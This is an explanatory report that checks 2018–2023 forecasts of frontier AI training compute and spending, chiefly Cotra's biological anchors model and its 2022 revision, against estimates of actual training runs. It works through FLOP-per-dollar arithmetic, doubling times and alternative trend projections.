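# Training Compute and Spending on the Largest AI Models since 2020, Compared with What Timeline Models Projected

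## The quantities being compared

A current AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a training run sets them. Thousands of specialized chips process text, images or simulated experience for weeks or months, adjusting the parameters after each batch so that the model's outputs improve slightly. Training compute is the total arithmetic in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seventy times as much.

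Between 2020 and 2022, several forecasters tried to estimate when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, which they called transformative AI, or TAI. The best-known attempt is the biological anchors model by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forecasts of this type project how much compute the largest training runs would use, and how much they would cost, by 2025 and afterwards. The first of those years have now passed, and Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, has estimated the compute and cost of the largest ones. We can therefore check the projections against Epoch AI's estimates, if both refer to the same quantity.

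### Why forecasters counted compute

Training compute is easier to agree on than how impressive AI systems are, since two people who look at the same training run will get roughly the same number of FLOP. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra explained her objection to extrapolating from impressiveness. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and so had a thousand years to go. Others argued that it had already solved vision, hearing, motor control and language, so a couple of years spent combining them would finish the job. Both groups were extrapolating from the same history, but they measured progress differently.

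OpenAI had made the same choice earlier. Its *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as *AI and compute*, named algorithms, data and compute as the inputs to progress and tracked compute because it could be quantified. The paper counted the compute used to train each model. It considered a company's total stock of chips a worse guide, because limits on parallel computation kept developers from using all of it on one model. Training compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the game Go. It would have risen only about sevenfold if it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

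Being able to measure compute does not show that it matters. The argument that it matters is partly historical. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, pointed out that many deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. Compute had also grown about ten billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. The 44-fold figure is the less reliable of the two because it comes from one image-recognition task. Better support comes from scaling laws, which are empirical patterns in which a model's error falls predictably as its compute grows, and from Epoch AI's estimate that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade came from scale.

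That leaves a third for everything else, some of which needed very little compute. OpenAI's list of important results that needed little compute includes the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. Training the paper's model took about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly one forty-thousandth of what GPT-3 used three years later. The example supports both sides of the argument, because the idea needed very little compute, but most of what people now associate with it came after developers had used far more.

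Training compute here covers only the final run. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and models they never release, which can cost more than the final run. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and it estimates the final runs of released models as a separate item. Comparing a forecast for one run with that $5 billion would wrongly make the forecast look far too low.

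### The identity

Everything that follows rests on one line of arithmetic:

**training compute (FLOP) = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar**

The line is true by definition, as long as both factors describe the same run. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) breaks FLOP per dollar into three parts: the chip's peak speed divided by its price, the fraction of peak speed the run achieves, and how long the developer uses the chip before replacing it. Epoch AI assumed that runs achieve 35% of peak speed and that developers replace chips after two years.

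A hypothetical chip that costs $20,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak provides 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar. Running at 35% of peak for two years (about 63 million seconds), it performs 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so a run that uses $100 million worth of chip time has a training compute of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute calculations need a separate factor for the length of the run only under some definitions of spending. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post that looks back on Cotra's model, multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and then by a third factor for longer training runs. That makes sense if "spending" means the purchase of chips and data centers, because the same chips do more work in a longer run. If it means the cost of the chip time the run uses, as in the identity above, a longer run already costs more, and a separate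 factor would count its length twice.

Errors in a forecast can also cancel out. A forecaster who overestimates spending by a factor of three and underestimates FLOP per dollar by a factor of three will get the compute exactly right, so spending and FLOP per dollar each need to be checked separately.

Dollars and FLOP also run into different limits, so it helps to keep them separate. Chip designers and manufacturers determine FLOP per dollar, which Epoch AI assumed doubles about every 2.5 years. Spending depends on how much a company is willing to put into one model, and it can rise much faster for a while, but not forever. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the growth in compute it had measured, even though absolute limits were still far away.

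### How a timeline model uses it

The identity gives one of the two curves in a compute-based timeline model. For each future year, the forecaster projects the most any developer would pay for one training run (the willingness to spend) and the FLOP a dollar will buy, and multiplies them to get affordable compute. The other curve is required compute, the FLOP needed to train a transformative model. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the requirement with 2020 algorithms by comparison with the human brain and with evolution, then lowered it over time as algorithms improve. The forecast is the year in which rising affordable compute meets falling required compute. Because nobody knows the requirement, Cotra used a probability distribution for it, which she told Filan spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The result for any year is then the probability that affordable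 compute has reached the requirement.

Cotra used the date when the required compute becomes affordable as a proxy for the arrival of TAI. She told Filan that TAI might come sooner if a set of specialized models did the job before any single model could, or later if developers lacked the data or the training environments. Open Philanthropy later extended her framework to study how fast AI would improve as it approached human level, again starting from the compute needed with 2020 algorithms. That requirement remains untested because nobody has trained a transformative model and counted the FLOP, but projections of affordable compute can be checked against the size and price of the runs developers had paid for by 2025.

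Training compute is the number of operations a training run performs. Effective compute multiplies that number by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP using algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10²⁷. Recent figures in Astral Codex Ten's post put growth at 3.6x a year for training compute and 10.7x for effective compute, so comparing a forecast of one with a measurement of the other produces an error that grows every year.

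### Doubling times and growth factors

Some authors report growth as a doubling time and others as a growth factor, the number by which the quantity multiplies in a year. If a quantity doubles every *m* months, it goes through 12/*m* doublings in a year, so

**growth factor = 2^(12/*m*)**

Three doubling times cover most of the relevant range. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI found in 2022 that training compute for notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Moore's law is usually given as a doubling every two years.

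| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth factor per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 3.5 | 11.5x | about 200,000x |
| 6 months | 2 | 4x | about 1,000x |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 1.4x | about 5.7x |

Doubling times that look similar can produce very different forecasts. From the same starting point, a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months will be about two hundred times larger after five years than one that doubles every 6 months.

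The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual growth factor, so growth of 5x a year gives 12/2.32, or 5.2 months. The third common unit is orders of magnitude per year, which is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor, or 0.7 for 5x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current rates, has all three of these numbers for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020. Percentages can also be confusing, because growth of 200% a year means growth by a factor of 3.

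Training compute is spending multiplied by chip performance per dollar, so its growth factor is the product of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49x, which multiply to 5.2x, close to the 5x it measures for compute directly. The match is partly luck, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. When growth is expressed in orders of magnitude, the rates add, so a forecaster can find one by subtraction. Epoch AI did this with data up to 2022, subtracting 0.12 a year for price-performance from 0.7 for compute to get 0.58 for cost. Fitting a line to the cost estimates themselves gave 0.51. That is decent agreement for such uncertain quantities, though the gap would amount to more than a factor of two after five years.

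### Level and growth rate

A projection has a level (the value it gives for a particular year) and a growth rate, and either can be right when the other is wrong. Suppose the largest training run measures 100 units in 2025 and runs grow 4x a year after that. Forecaster A projected 100 units for 2025 and growth of 1.5x a year afterward. Forecaster B projected 10 units for 2025 and growth of 4x a year.

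| Year | Measured | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 2026 | 400 | 150 | 40 |
| 2027 | 1,600 | 225 | 160 |
| 2028 | 6,400 | 338 | 640 |

In 2025 A is exactly right and B is ten times too low. By 2028 B is still ten times too low, while A is nineteen times too low and its error is still growing. For a timeline, the dates matter more than the sizes of these errors. If TAI needed 6,400 units, the measured runs would reach that level in 2028, B's projection about twenty months later, and A's in 2035. B's error in the level delays its date by a fixed amount (the logarithm of the error divided by the logarithm of the growth factor), but A's error in the growth rate causes a longer delay the further away the requirement is.

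To test the growth rate separately from the starting level, Epoch AI started from GPT-3's measured compute and calculated what steady growth would have implied for later record-holders. Growth of 4x a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release and 5x gives 3 × 10²⁵, on either side of the estimated 2 × 10²⁵. But Epoch AI had fitted the 4x to 5x range to data that include those later models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. With only the data available before GPT-3, the fitted rates run from 3.2x to 6.9x, depending on which models are included. Those rates would put GPT-4 between about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold range less than three years out, even for a forecaster in 2020 who knew the starting level exactly and assumed the trend would continue.

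### Making the comparison fair

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* previously compared a timeline model input by input, setting Cotra's assumptions beside forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It treated the starting value of FLOP per dollar separately from its doubling time, converted units, and paired a tournament question about 2024 with Cotra's figure for 2025. Such mismatches are normal, and a one-year gap alone changes the compute of the largest training run by a factor of 4 or 5.

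With measured runs in place of rival forecasts, the work goes in this order:

1. Read what the forecaster projected: which quantity, for which calendar year, in which year's dollars, and in which version if the forecaster revised it later.
2. Estimate the training compute of the largest runs in those years, with a range. "Largest" can only mean the largest run that somebody has been able to estimate, since developers often do not publish the figure.
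3. Estimate what the same runs cost, counting only what the forecaster counted.
4. Divide the projected level by the measured level for the same year, first for compute and then for spending and FLOP per dollar separately, so that errors cannot hide behind each other.
5. Compare growth rates over the same span of years, in the same unit, and work out how many years of error in the forecast date a wrong rate can explain.
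6. Carry the projection past 2025 and compare it with the newest runs and with what developers plan to build, because a rate that was slightly wrong in 2025 will be easier to see by then.

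## What Cotra's model projected in 2020 and 2022

Cotra finished the biological anchors report in July 2020, when the most expensive published training run had cost about a million dollars. The forecasts that can now be checked are in its fourth part, *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*. They cover algorithmic progress, FLOP per dollar, and willingness to spend, and the last two can be tested against the measured runs.

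Most of Cotra's report estimates how much compute a transformative model would need. In 2022 she described its price and spending forecasts as simple trendlines that she had not thought about very hard. For price and spending, unlike required compute, the report gives a single value per year. Any range has to come from the spreadsheets published with it, which include her best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions. Her best guess for the cost of the largest training run in 2025 was $1 billion, and her conservative forecast was $300 million.

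### FLOP per dollar

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which customers could rent for about $1 an hour, and she assumed that training runs use about a third of a chip's peak speed. At that price, 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar implies that the chip sustains about 2.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and has a peak speed of roughly 8 × 10¹³. She revisited the choice of chip, the price and the one-third assumption in 2022.

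Cotra then assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years. Two doublings from 2020 give 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025.

The 2.5-year doubling time is a compromise between two trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's explanations of it. From 2008 to 2018 the doubling time had been around 3.5 years, and she thought this recent data was probably the better guide because it might reflect diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes in the type of hardware, so she didn't want to extrapolate one slow decade over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that the A100, Nvidia's successor to the V100, fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

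She also expected a one-time gain of about 6x over the next five to ten years, as manufacturers specialized their chips for deep learning. About 3x would come from reducing the share of a chip's cost that went to moving data, which was 70% to 80% for a GPU (the type of chip that most developers use for training). The other 2x would come from calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If the whole gain arrived within five years, it would exceed the fourfold improvement she projected for 2020 to 2025. If it took ten years, it would provide 6x of a projected 16x, and the rest would have to come from something else.

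Cotra considered these price forecasts the most likely of all her numbers to be "knowably mistaken". Semiconductor industry professionals write detailed forecasts of these quantities, but she had not read them or interviewed any hardware experts. She trusted her forecasts more up to about 2040 than after it, when they depend on whether technologies such as optical computing succeed.

### The billion-dollar run

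Cotra based her starting level of spending on AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would cost a little over $1 million at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She guessed that companies had already completed unpublished runs 2 to 8 times as large, costing $2 million to $8 million, for example to train the language models behind Google Assistant or Google Translate. GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, falls near the bottom of that range.

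Cotra forecast when a developer would first complete a run of a given size, and she expected a delay before anyone published it. This makes the forecast harder to refute. If the largest known run of 2025 cost less than $1 billion, someone could still defend the forecast by arguing that a company had completed a larger one in private. Measured runs give only a minimum for the largest run completed, and the strength of that defense depends on how likely it is that a run several times larger stayed hidden.

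To get from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, spending has to double about every six months. Cotra expected this because it matched her understanding of how quickly spending had been growing and because companies such as Google could afford it. She also thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay for runs costing a few hundred million dollars, even if the runs produced only promising research or a small commercial gain.

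Cotra's argument from excitement supports spending of a few hundred million dollars, which is closer to her conservative forecast of $300 million than to her best guess of $1 billion. Reaching $1 billion would also require the trend to continue or models to earn substantial revenue. Still, $1 billion was a fairly cautious extrapolation. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI measured in 2018, for five years after AlphaStar, the largest run in 2025 would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 65 times what Cotra's figures imply.

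Cotra also made two predictions for the years in between, which *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes. She thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Steady growth from AlphaStar's cost to $1 billion would reach only about $4 million and $16 million on those dates. Starting instead from $8 million, the top of her range for unpublished runs, gives about $21 million and $55 million, which is much closer to her predictions.

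Growth from $20 million to $80 million in one year is also a doubling every six months. At that rate, spending would have reached $1 billion before the end of 2023, so Cotra either expected spending to slow well before 2025 or left some room for error in the $1 billion figure.

Her figure covers only the compute for the final run. In 2020 she estimated that a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, and she expected this ratio to fall to between 2 and 10. When a final run costs $1 million, the researchers cost far more than the chips and developers gain little by economizing on the rest of the project, but at $1 billion the incentive to economize is much stronger. That fall in the ratio would let developers spend 5 to 10 times as much on final runs without increasing their total budgets, so part of the thousandfold growth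 could come from shifting money within existing budgets. At the lower ratio, a $1 billion run is part of a project costing $2 billion to $10 billion.

### Spending after 2025

For spending after 2025, Cotra estimated what a company could afford to pay for a training run in 2040 if it had already done a $1 billion run and believed that a larger one might produce a transformative model. She then worked out the growth rate that connects the two amounts, instead of extrapolating a trend.

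Cotra started with how much cash large technology companies held. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Large technology companies tend to have a market value of about ten times their cash, which for these companies meant close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a transformative AI project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. She also expected these companies to make up a growing share of the economy if AI kept improving. She concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by about 2040. Allowing for the whole project to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, she settled on $100 billion for the run itself.

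If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion to $500 billion, that last step of dividing by 2 to 10 gives $20 billion to $250 billion. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would double every 3.5 years at the low end and every 1.9 years at the high end. Cotra's $100 billion is in the upper part of the range.

Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion over fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra described this as about two years, and the template spreadsheet uses 2. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, however, lists her doubling time as 2.5 years, even though it also summarizes her argument as leading to 2. According to the post, 2.5 is the model's input for growth at the start of the period, and Cotra agreed when she reviewed the post that it made sense to apply it from 2025 onward. The 2.5 figure probably comes from her best-guess spreadsheet,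 and the 2 from the template and the text. Annual growth is similar in both cases (1.32x and 1.41x), but by 2040 spending reaches $64 billion at 2.5 years per doubling and $181 billion at 2, compared with $100 billion in her argument.

Cotra estimated the 2040 figure separately, so it doesn't depend on the 2025 figure being right. If the largest run of 2025 had cost $100 million, spending would have to double every 1.5 years to reach $100 billion in 2040. But someone who enters a lower 2025 cost in the spreadsheet without changing the doubling time will get lower spending in every year until spending reaches the cap. Her reasoning implies that faster growth would make up part of the shortfall by 2040, which the spreadsheet doesn't include.

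Spending can't double every two years forever, so Cotra capped the cost of one training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year. She compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's US GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Cotra thought transformative AI would be worth more than either, so she allowed for a project costing 1% of GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. She assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which gives the 1% cap.

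The cap of 1% of US GDP is generous. It allows for a project about 1.4 times as expensive, relative to the economy, as the government-funded Apollo program in its peak years. Epoch AI calculated that 1% of US GDP was $233 billion in 2021. If spending doubles every two years from $1 billion in 2025, it reaches the cap in about 2042. In the model, spending growth slows gradually as spending nears the cap. Neither the cap nor the slowdown affects the forecasts for 2025 or the few years after it.

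### The compute path

Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the size of the largest run Cotra's model allows:

- In 2020, $1 million to $8 million × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 1 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP.
- In 2025, $1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The projected growth rate from 2020 to 2025 depends on which 2020 run is the starting point. From AlphaStar, which cost $1 million, spending grows 1,000-fold in five years, or 4.0x a year. FLOP per dollar grows 1.32x a year, so compute grows 5.3x a year. From an unpublished run that cost $8 million, spending grows 125-fold, or 2.6x a year, and compute grows 3.5x a year. From GPT-3, compute grows 4.2x a year.

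From 2025 onward, spending grows 1.41x a year. The price trend doesn't change, so compute grows 1.41 × 1.32, or about 1.9x a year (1.7x if spending doubles every 2.5 years). This is what the path looks like with the template's growth rates, before any slowdown near the cap:

| Year | Cost of the largest run (2020 dollars) | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth over the previous five years |
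|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1M to $8M | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 1 × 10²³ to 8 × 10²³ | |
| 2025 | $1B | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 500x to 4,000x |
| 2030 | $5.7B | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 23x |
| 2035 | $32B | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 23x |
| 2040 | $181B | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 23x |

In Cotra's model, training compute grows several-fold a year until 2025 because developers rapidly increase spending on each run. After 2025 it grows less than twofold a year, and rising spending contributes only slightly more than cheaper chips do. Spending could grow so fast at first because it started so low. At 4x a year, it would have risen from $1 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion by 2030, so Cotra projected a slowdown without predicting any particular problem in 2025.

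Cotra projected growth of 3.5x to 5.3x a year up to 2025 and 1.9x a year after that, so a fair test compares actual growth in each period with the rate she projected for it. The first phase is easy to miss because the spreadsheet starts in 2025, with a $1 billion run. She expected spending to double every six months until then and every two years afterward.

Cotra's costs are in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so $1 billion in her forecast is about $1.2 billion in 2025 dollars. It's also unclear what date the 2025 forecast applies to. The spreadsheet has a single value for the year, but Cotra later wrote of a billion-dollar run "by 2025", which could mean before the year began. The choice of date changes the projection by less than a factor of two if compute is already growing at the slow rate, but by as much as a factor of five if the fast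 phase lasts to the end of the year.

### The August 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra decided that her starting value for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, and made three corrections.

The V100 was the most advanced chip on the market when Cotra wrote the report, but Nvidia had released it in 2018, and she later thought that her number described 2018 or 2019 better than 2020. The A100, released in late 2020, provided 2 to 3 times as much compute per dollar. She had also used the rental price for ordinary customers, while large companies paid another 2 to 3 times less. She had assumed that runs use a third of peak speed, but developers had since improved this to perhaps a half, a gain of 1.5x.

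The midpoints of her ranges give a correction of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4x. This raises FLOP per dollar in 2020 from 10¹⁷ to 9.4 × 10¹⁷, and two doublings bring it to about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025. The ends of her ranges give a correction between 6x and 13.5x, and a 2025 value between 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and 5.4 × 10¹⁸.

The price correction is the clearest case of a mistake, because large companies, which do the largest runs, paid less than the public rental price in 2020. The utilization correction reflects later progress, since Cotra said that developers were achieving about a third when she wrote the report. The chip correction is a bit of both. If the V100 figure described 2018, two years of her own trend would have raised it by 1.7x, and only the rest of the 2.5x is a departure from the trend.

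Cotra kept the 2.5-year doubling time. She understood that it had roughly held, although she hadn't looked into it deeply, and she described the change as a one-time increase in the starting point. She also now thought that a better model would make hardware and algorithmic progress depend on research spending. If AI products made money, investment would increase and progress would probably be faster than her trendlines. In the same revision, she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, with the correction to FLOP per dollar last.

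After a market downturn that had hit technology companies especially hard, she also thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report. She gave no probability or new dollar figure, and *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* still uses $1 billion as her forecast for 2025. That seems right, because "a little less likely" doesn't imply a forecast as low as $300 million.

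The two changes pull the compute forecast in opposite directions, but the change in price is much larger:

| Cost of the largest run in 2025 | At the 2020 value (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar) | At the 2022 value (3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million (conservative) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| $1 billion (best guess) | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

At 2022 prices, the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that Cotra had projected for 2025 would cost about $105 million instead of $1 billion. A $1 billion run would be more than nine times larger than she first projected. Because the 2020 starting point is the same, compute would have to grow 5.4x to 8.2x a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 3.5x to 5.3x under the original inputs. Her forecast that spending would double every six months was already ambitious when a dollar bought 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so combining it with the 2022 price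 gives the most aggressive reading of her model for 2025.

Any assessment of Cotra's accuracy therefore depends on which version is being judged. Astral Codex Ten judged that she was "pretty close" on both willingness to spend and FLOP per dollar. Her two values for FLOP per dollar in 2025 differ by more than a factor of nine, so at least one of them must be off by more than a factor of three.

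## What other forecasts of the period projected

Cotra expected the largest training runs to grow several-fold a year until 2025 and less than twofold a year afterward. Other forecasters between 2018 and 2023 looked at much the same history, and their projections differ mainly in how long the fast growth lasts. Some fitted a line to past training runs and extended it. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a large group of people for their forecasts. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy built a model in which spending depends on how useful AI has become.

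### The 3.4-month trend and what it would cost

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, or 11.5x a year, was the fastest growth rate that any of these forecasters used. *AI and compute* covered well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it. When a paper described its model fully, OpenAI's researchers counted the additions and multiplications for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, training time and an assumed utilization, usually a third. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the two methods gave answers that differed by less than 10%.

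An error of that size in one model barely changes the slope of a line that rises 300,000-fold. The choice of models matters more, because there were only 15 and the largest, AlphaGo Zero, came near the end of the period, where an unusually large model affects the slope most.

OpenAI said the trend could continue for "several more years" if companies had a strong enough incentive to fund much larger training runs. It argued that they could afford to, because the largest runs of 2018 used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars and companies used most of their neural-network compute to run models rather than train them. OpenAI gave no end date for the trend and warned against being confident that growth would stop soon.

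Lohn and Musser (2022), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated in *AI and Compute* what it would cost to continue the growth in training compute described in OpenAI's analysis of the same name. Assuming that Google's TPU v3 chips were rented at the advertised price and ran at full speed the whole time, they got a cost of about $450 per petaFLOPS-day (10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). That is 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, about twice Cotra's original value for 2020.

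At that price GPT-3 cost $1.65 million. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the truth, but they kept their prices low so as not to exaggerate the problem. They then followed the 3.4-month trend forward from the end of 2021, when it implied a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the trend | What else cost that much |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
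| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | Finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | more than $20 trillion | US GDP |

Because growth is so fast, changing most other assumptions has little effect on the dates. If FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, the trend would pass US GDP in November 2026, five months later than with constant prices. If it doubled every two years, the trend would pass GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP, more than twice what Cotra's figure of 3.6% over four years implies. Using her figure would move the date when the trend passes Apollo's cost by only four or five months.

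They also checked whether there would be enough chips. They estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year, which they thought was probably too high, and that each chip lasted three years. By December 2025, one model on the trend would need all of those chips for their full three years. If their chip estimate was off by a factor of ten, the date would move by a year.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend in training compute would break within two to three years, by 2024 or 2025. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and more of the progress to come from algorithms and specialized applications. They thought the break might already have started, because GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days when the trend implied 20,000.

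The argument against the 3.4-month trend is very strong, but it doesn't show what growth rate would replace it. Spending that doubled every six months from GPT-3's $1.65 million would reach US GDP in about 2032 if chip prices stayed constant. A developer could follow that slower trend for years after the faster one became impossible. The claim that AI progress would soon have to rely less on compute therefore also requires an argument that growth would fall well below 4x a year.

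They did estimate the cost of two future models. A model with a hundred times GPT-3's parameters, which they called GPT-4, would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. One with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they considered well within the budget of a national government. They thought money was arguably a smaller obstacle at this size than splitting one model across thousands of chips without leaving them waiting on each other for too long.

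### One trend or two

By 2022 the historical data were much better. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) covered 123 milestone systems published since 1952. The researchers found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, and every 5.7 months (range 4.3 to 9.0) for ordinary milestone models after 2010. The later rate is equivalent to 4.3x growth a year (range 2.5x to 6.9x).

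"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also treats separately 16 models that large companies had trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute as ordinary models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute for this group grew 2.3x a year, with a range of 1.6x to 2.9x, doubling only every 9.9 months.

The split helps explain why earlier studies had disagreed so much. OpenAI's sample began with ordinary models and ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the very large ones, so a single line through both was steeper than either trend. Lyzhov, who extended OpenAI's data in 2021, found slower growth. GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, and he estimated a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. His comparison started from an unusually large model, so later growth looked slow.

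Sevilla and colleagues described past growth but made no forecast, so anyone extending their results had to choose between the two trends. Their line for the very large models reaches about 8 × 10²³ FLOP at the start of 2022. From there, growth of 2.3x a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start of 2025, and growth of 4.3x a year gives 6 × 10²⁵.

The evidence for the slower trend was weak, though it was the obvious choice for forecasting the largest runs. Sevilla and colleagues had chosen the models in the large group by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fit their choice. They warned that the slowdown might be noise. When they looked only at models that had set a record for compute, they found that growth was as fast after September 2015 as before.

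The slower trend also couldn't continue for long, because at these growth rates the ordinary models would catch up with the very large ones around 2028. At the start of 2022, the very large models were only about 40 times larger than the ordinary trend. Epoch AI made the same point about costs in January 2023. It attributed much of the slow growth to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which were exceptionally large for their time and make later models look less extreme. It still thought spending on the largest runs had grown more slowly than spending on milestone models overall.

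### Projections with a slowdown built in

Even 4x annual growth in training compute must eventually slow to roughly the rate at which chips get cheaper and the economy grows. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) examined how long OpenAI's trend could continue before it became unaffordable. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* repeated the analysis with the slower six-month doubling time to estimate when growth would slow.

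How long training compute can keep doubling every six months depends mainly on how quickly computation gets cheaper. If its cost falls tenfold every 12 years, the doubling could last about 8 more years. If it falls tenfold every 7 years, with some help from specialized chips, the doubling could last about 12 years, and if it falls tenfold every 4 years, about 18. Epoch AI gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, respectively.

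It then simulated 10,000 paths. Each path started in 2022 near the fast growth rate and moved gradually toward a doubling every 20 months or so, with the two rates getting roughly equal weight on the date drawn for the slowdown. The median path looks like this:

| Year | Largest run, median (FLOP) | 95% interval (FLOP) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ | |
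| 2030 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 3.6x |
| 2040 | 3 × 10³² | 2 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁴ | 2.4x |

The interval for 2025 spans less than a factor of ten because most of the simulated slowdown comes later. The interval for 2030 spans a factor of almost 600, and the main uncertainty is when the fast growth ends.

Epoch AI's median projection for 2025 is a fifth of the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Cotra's original path, but its median for 2030 is five times her 9 × 10²⁷. The order reverses because she slowed growth in 2025, while Epoch AI slowed it gradually over the following decade. Epoch AI said its figures were projections of historical trends, not its best guess about the future, and expected them to be poor predictions, partly because Moore's law might break down. In 2046, its median path passes the midpoint of Cotra's estimates of required compute, assuming no algorithmic progress.

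Epoch AI published a best guess for cost. It had estimated that cost grew 3.1x a year across 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, and 1.6x a year among the large ones. At the faster rate, starting from Minerva, a Google model that cost about $3.3 million, the cost of the largest training run would pass 1% of US GDP in 2032.

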